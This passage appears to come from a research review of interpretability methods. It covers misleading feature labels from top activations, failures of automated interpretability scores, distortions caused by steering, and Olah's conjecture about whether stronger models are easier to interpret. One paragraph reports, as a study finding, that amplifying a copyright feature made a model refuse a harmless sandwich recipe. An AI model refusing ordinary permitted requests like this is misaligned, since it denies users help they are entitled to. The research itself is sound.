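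People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but Kerrigan and colleagues show that this can mislead. One feature in their news classifier seemed to represent nuclear weapons at its highest values but responded to international conflict in general at lower values. Another responded to the Space Shuttle at its highest values, but to the verb "shuttled" and a different "Enterprise" at lower values. They call this pattern common but give only these two examples, and they cite earlier work that found low activations noisier and less important.

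The strongest examples of a feature can hide its main meaning. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 2 for a story about conflict and by another 1 if the conflict involves nuclear weapons. Its strongest examples will all involve nuclear weapons, even though conflict supplies two thirds of their activation. If one in twenty conflict stories mentions nuclear weapons, the label "nuclear weapons" is wrong for 95% of the inputs that activate the unit. The earlier ranking problem was similar, because the top-ranked cases also benefited from several factors at once.

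A feature's name can also be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that scored above 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability but did not respond to new passages written to activate them. Three may have failed to respond because their passages began with the relevant text. The others may depend on some condition that their apparent meaning leaves out. Examining inputs from the whole range of activation, and writing new ones, would catch many of these errors.

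*Steering*, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activity, carries a related risk. Strong steering can create activity that never occurred in training, so the output depends on how the later layers extrapolate. Suppose the added activity is ten times as large as the original and at right angles to it. A layer that rescales the total to its usual size then shrinks the original activity to about a tenth of its strength. The intervention has strengthened one feature and greatly weakened the others, and either effect may have changed the output.

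Jiralerspong and Bricken found that strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering it in the opposite direction stopped the refusals, but the text became much less coherent, and the model mostly invented the material it claimed to reproduce. The feature clearly affects refusal, but these results do not show how much it contributes at ordinary values. The evidence for the two political features is stronger, because the text stayed coherent across the range of strengths tested. Some other features had a clear meaning in their strongest examples but no consistent effect when steered. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the effect of steering varied widely between inputs.

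Smaller pushes keep the activity within its normal range, but their effects may be too small to detect. Even a push of the right size is an imperfect substitute for an extreme input, which would change many features at once.

### Whether better models are easier to interpret

Every method that lists features depends on people understanding those features. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's conjecture that this becomes harder and then easier as models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to represent the right concepts cleanly, so they use confused mixtures. Still stronger models have room for clear concepts that people often share. Olah expected models to become harder to understand again once they develop concepts that people lack.

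Work on superposition gives a reason to expect the middle part of this curve, because stored features overlap less in wider networks. The bracket networks fit it only partly. Many of the deeper networks had a head that tracked nesting, but none of the one-layer networks did. However, two-layer networks learned the nesting rule more consistently than three-layer networks, whose behaviour varied greatly.

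*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) provides the most direct evidence against the conjecture. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Across nine vision models, neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to understand, and no newer model did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. However, the study tested single units, and a sparse autoencoder might find clear features spread over many of them. It also used extreme activations, so it could not show whether the same interpretation held at moderate ones.

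Sparse autoencoders have not settled the question. A fair comparison between small and large models would need a reliable score for how well people understand a feature. The eight features that ignored matching text show that a high automated score can be wrong. Even if Olah is right, a clear feature need not be the core feature. "Water in the background" is easy to understand, but a network that classifies birds by it will still misclassify a waterbird on land.
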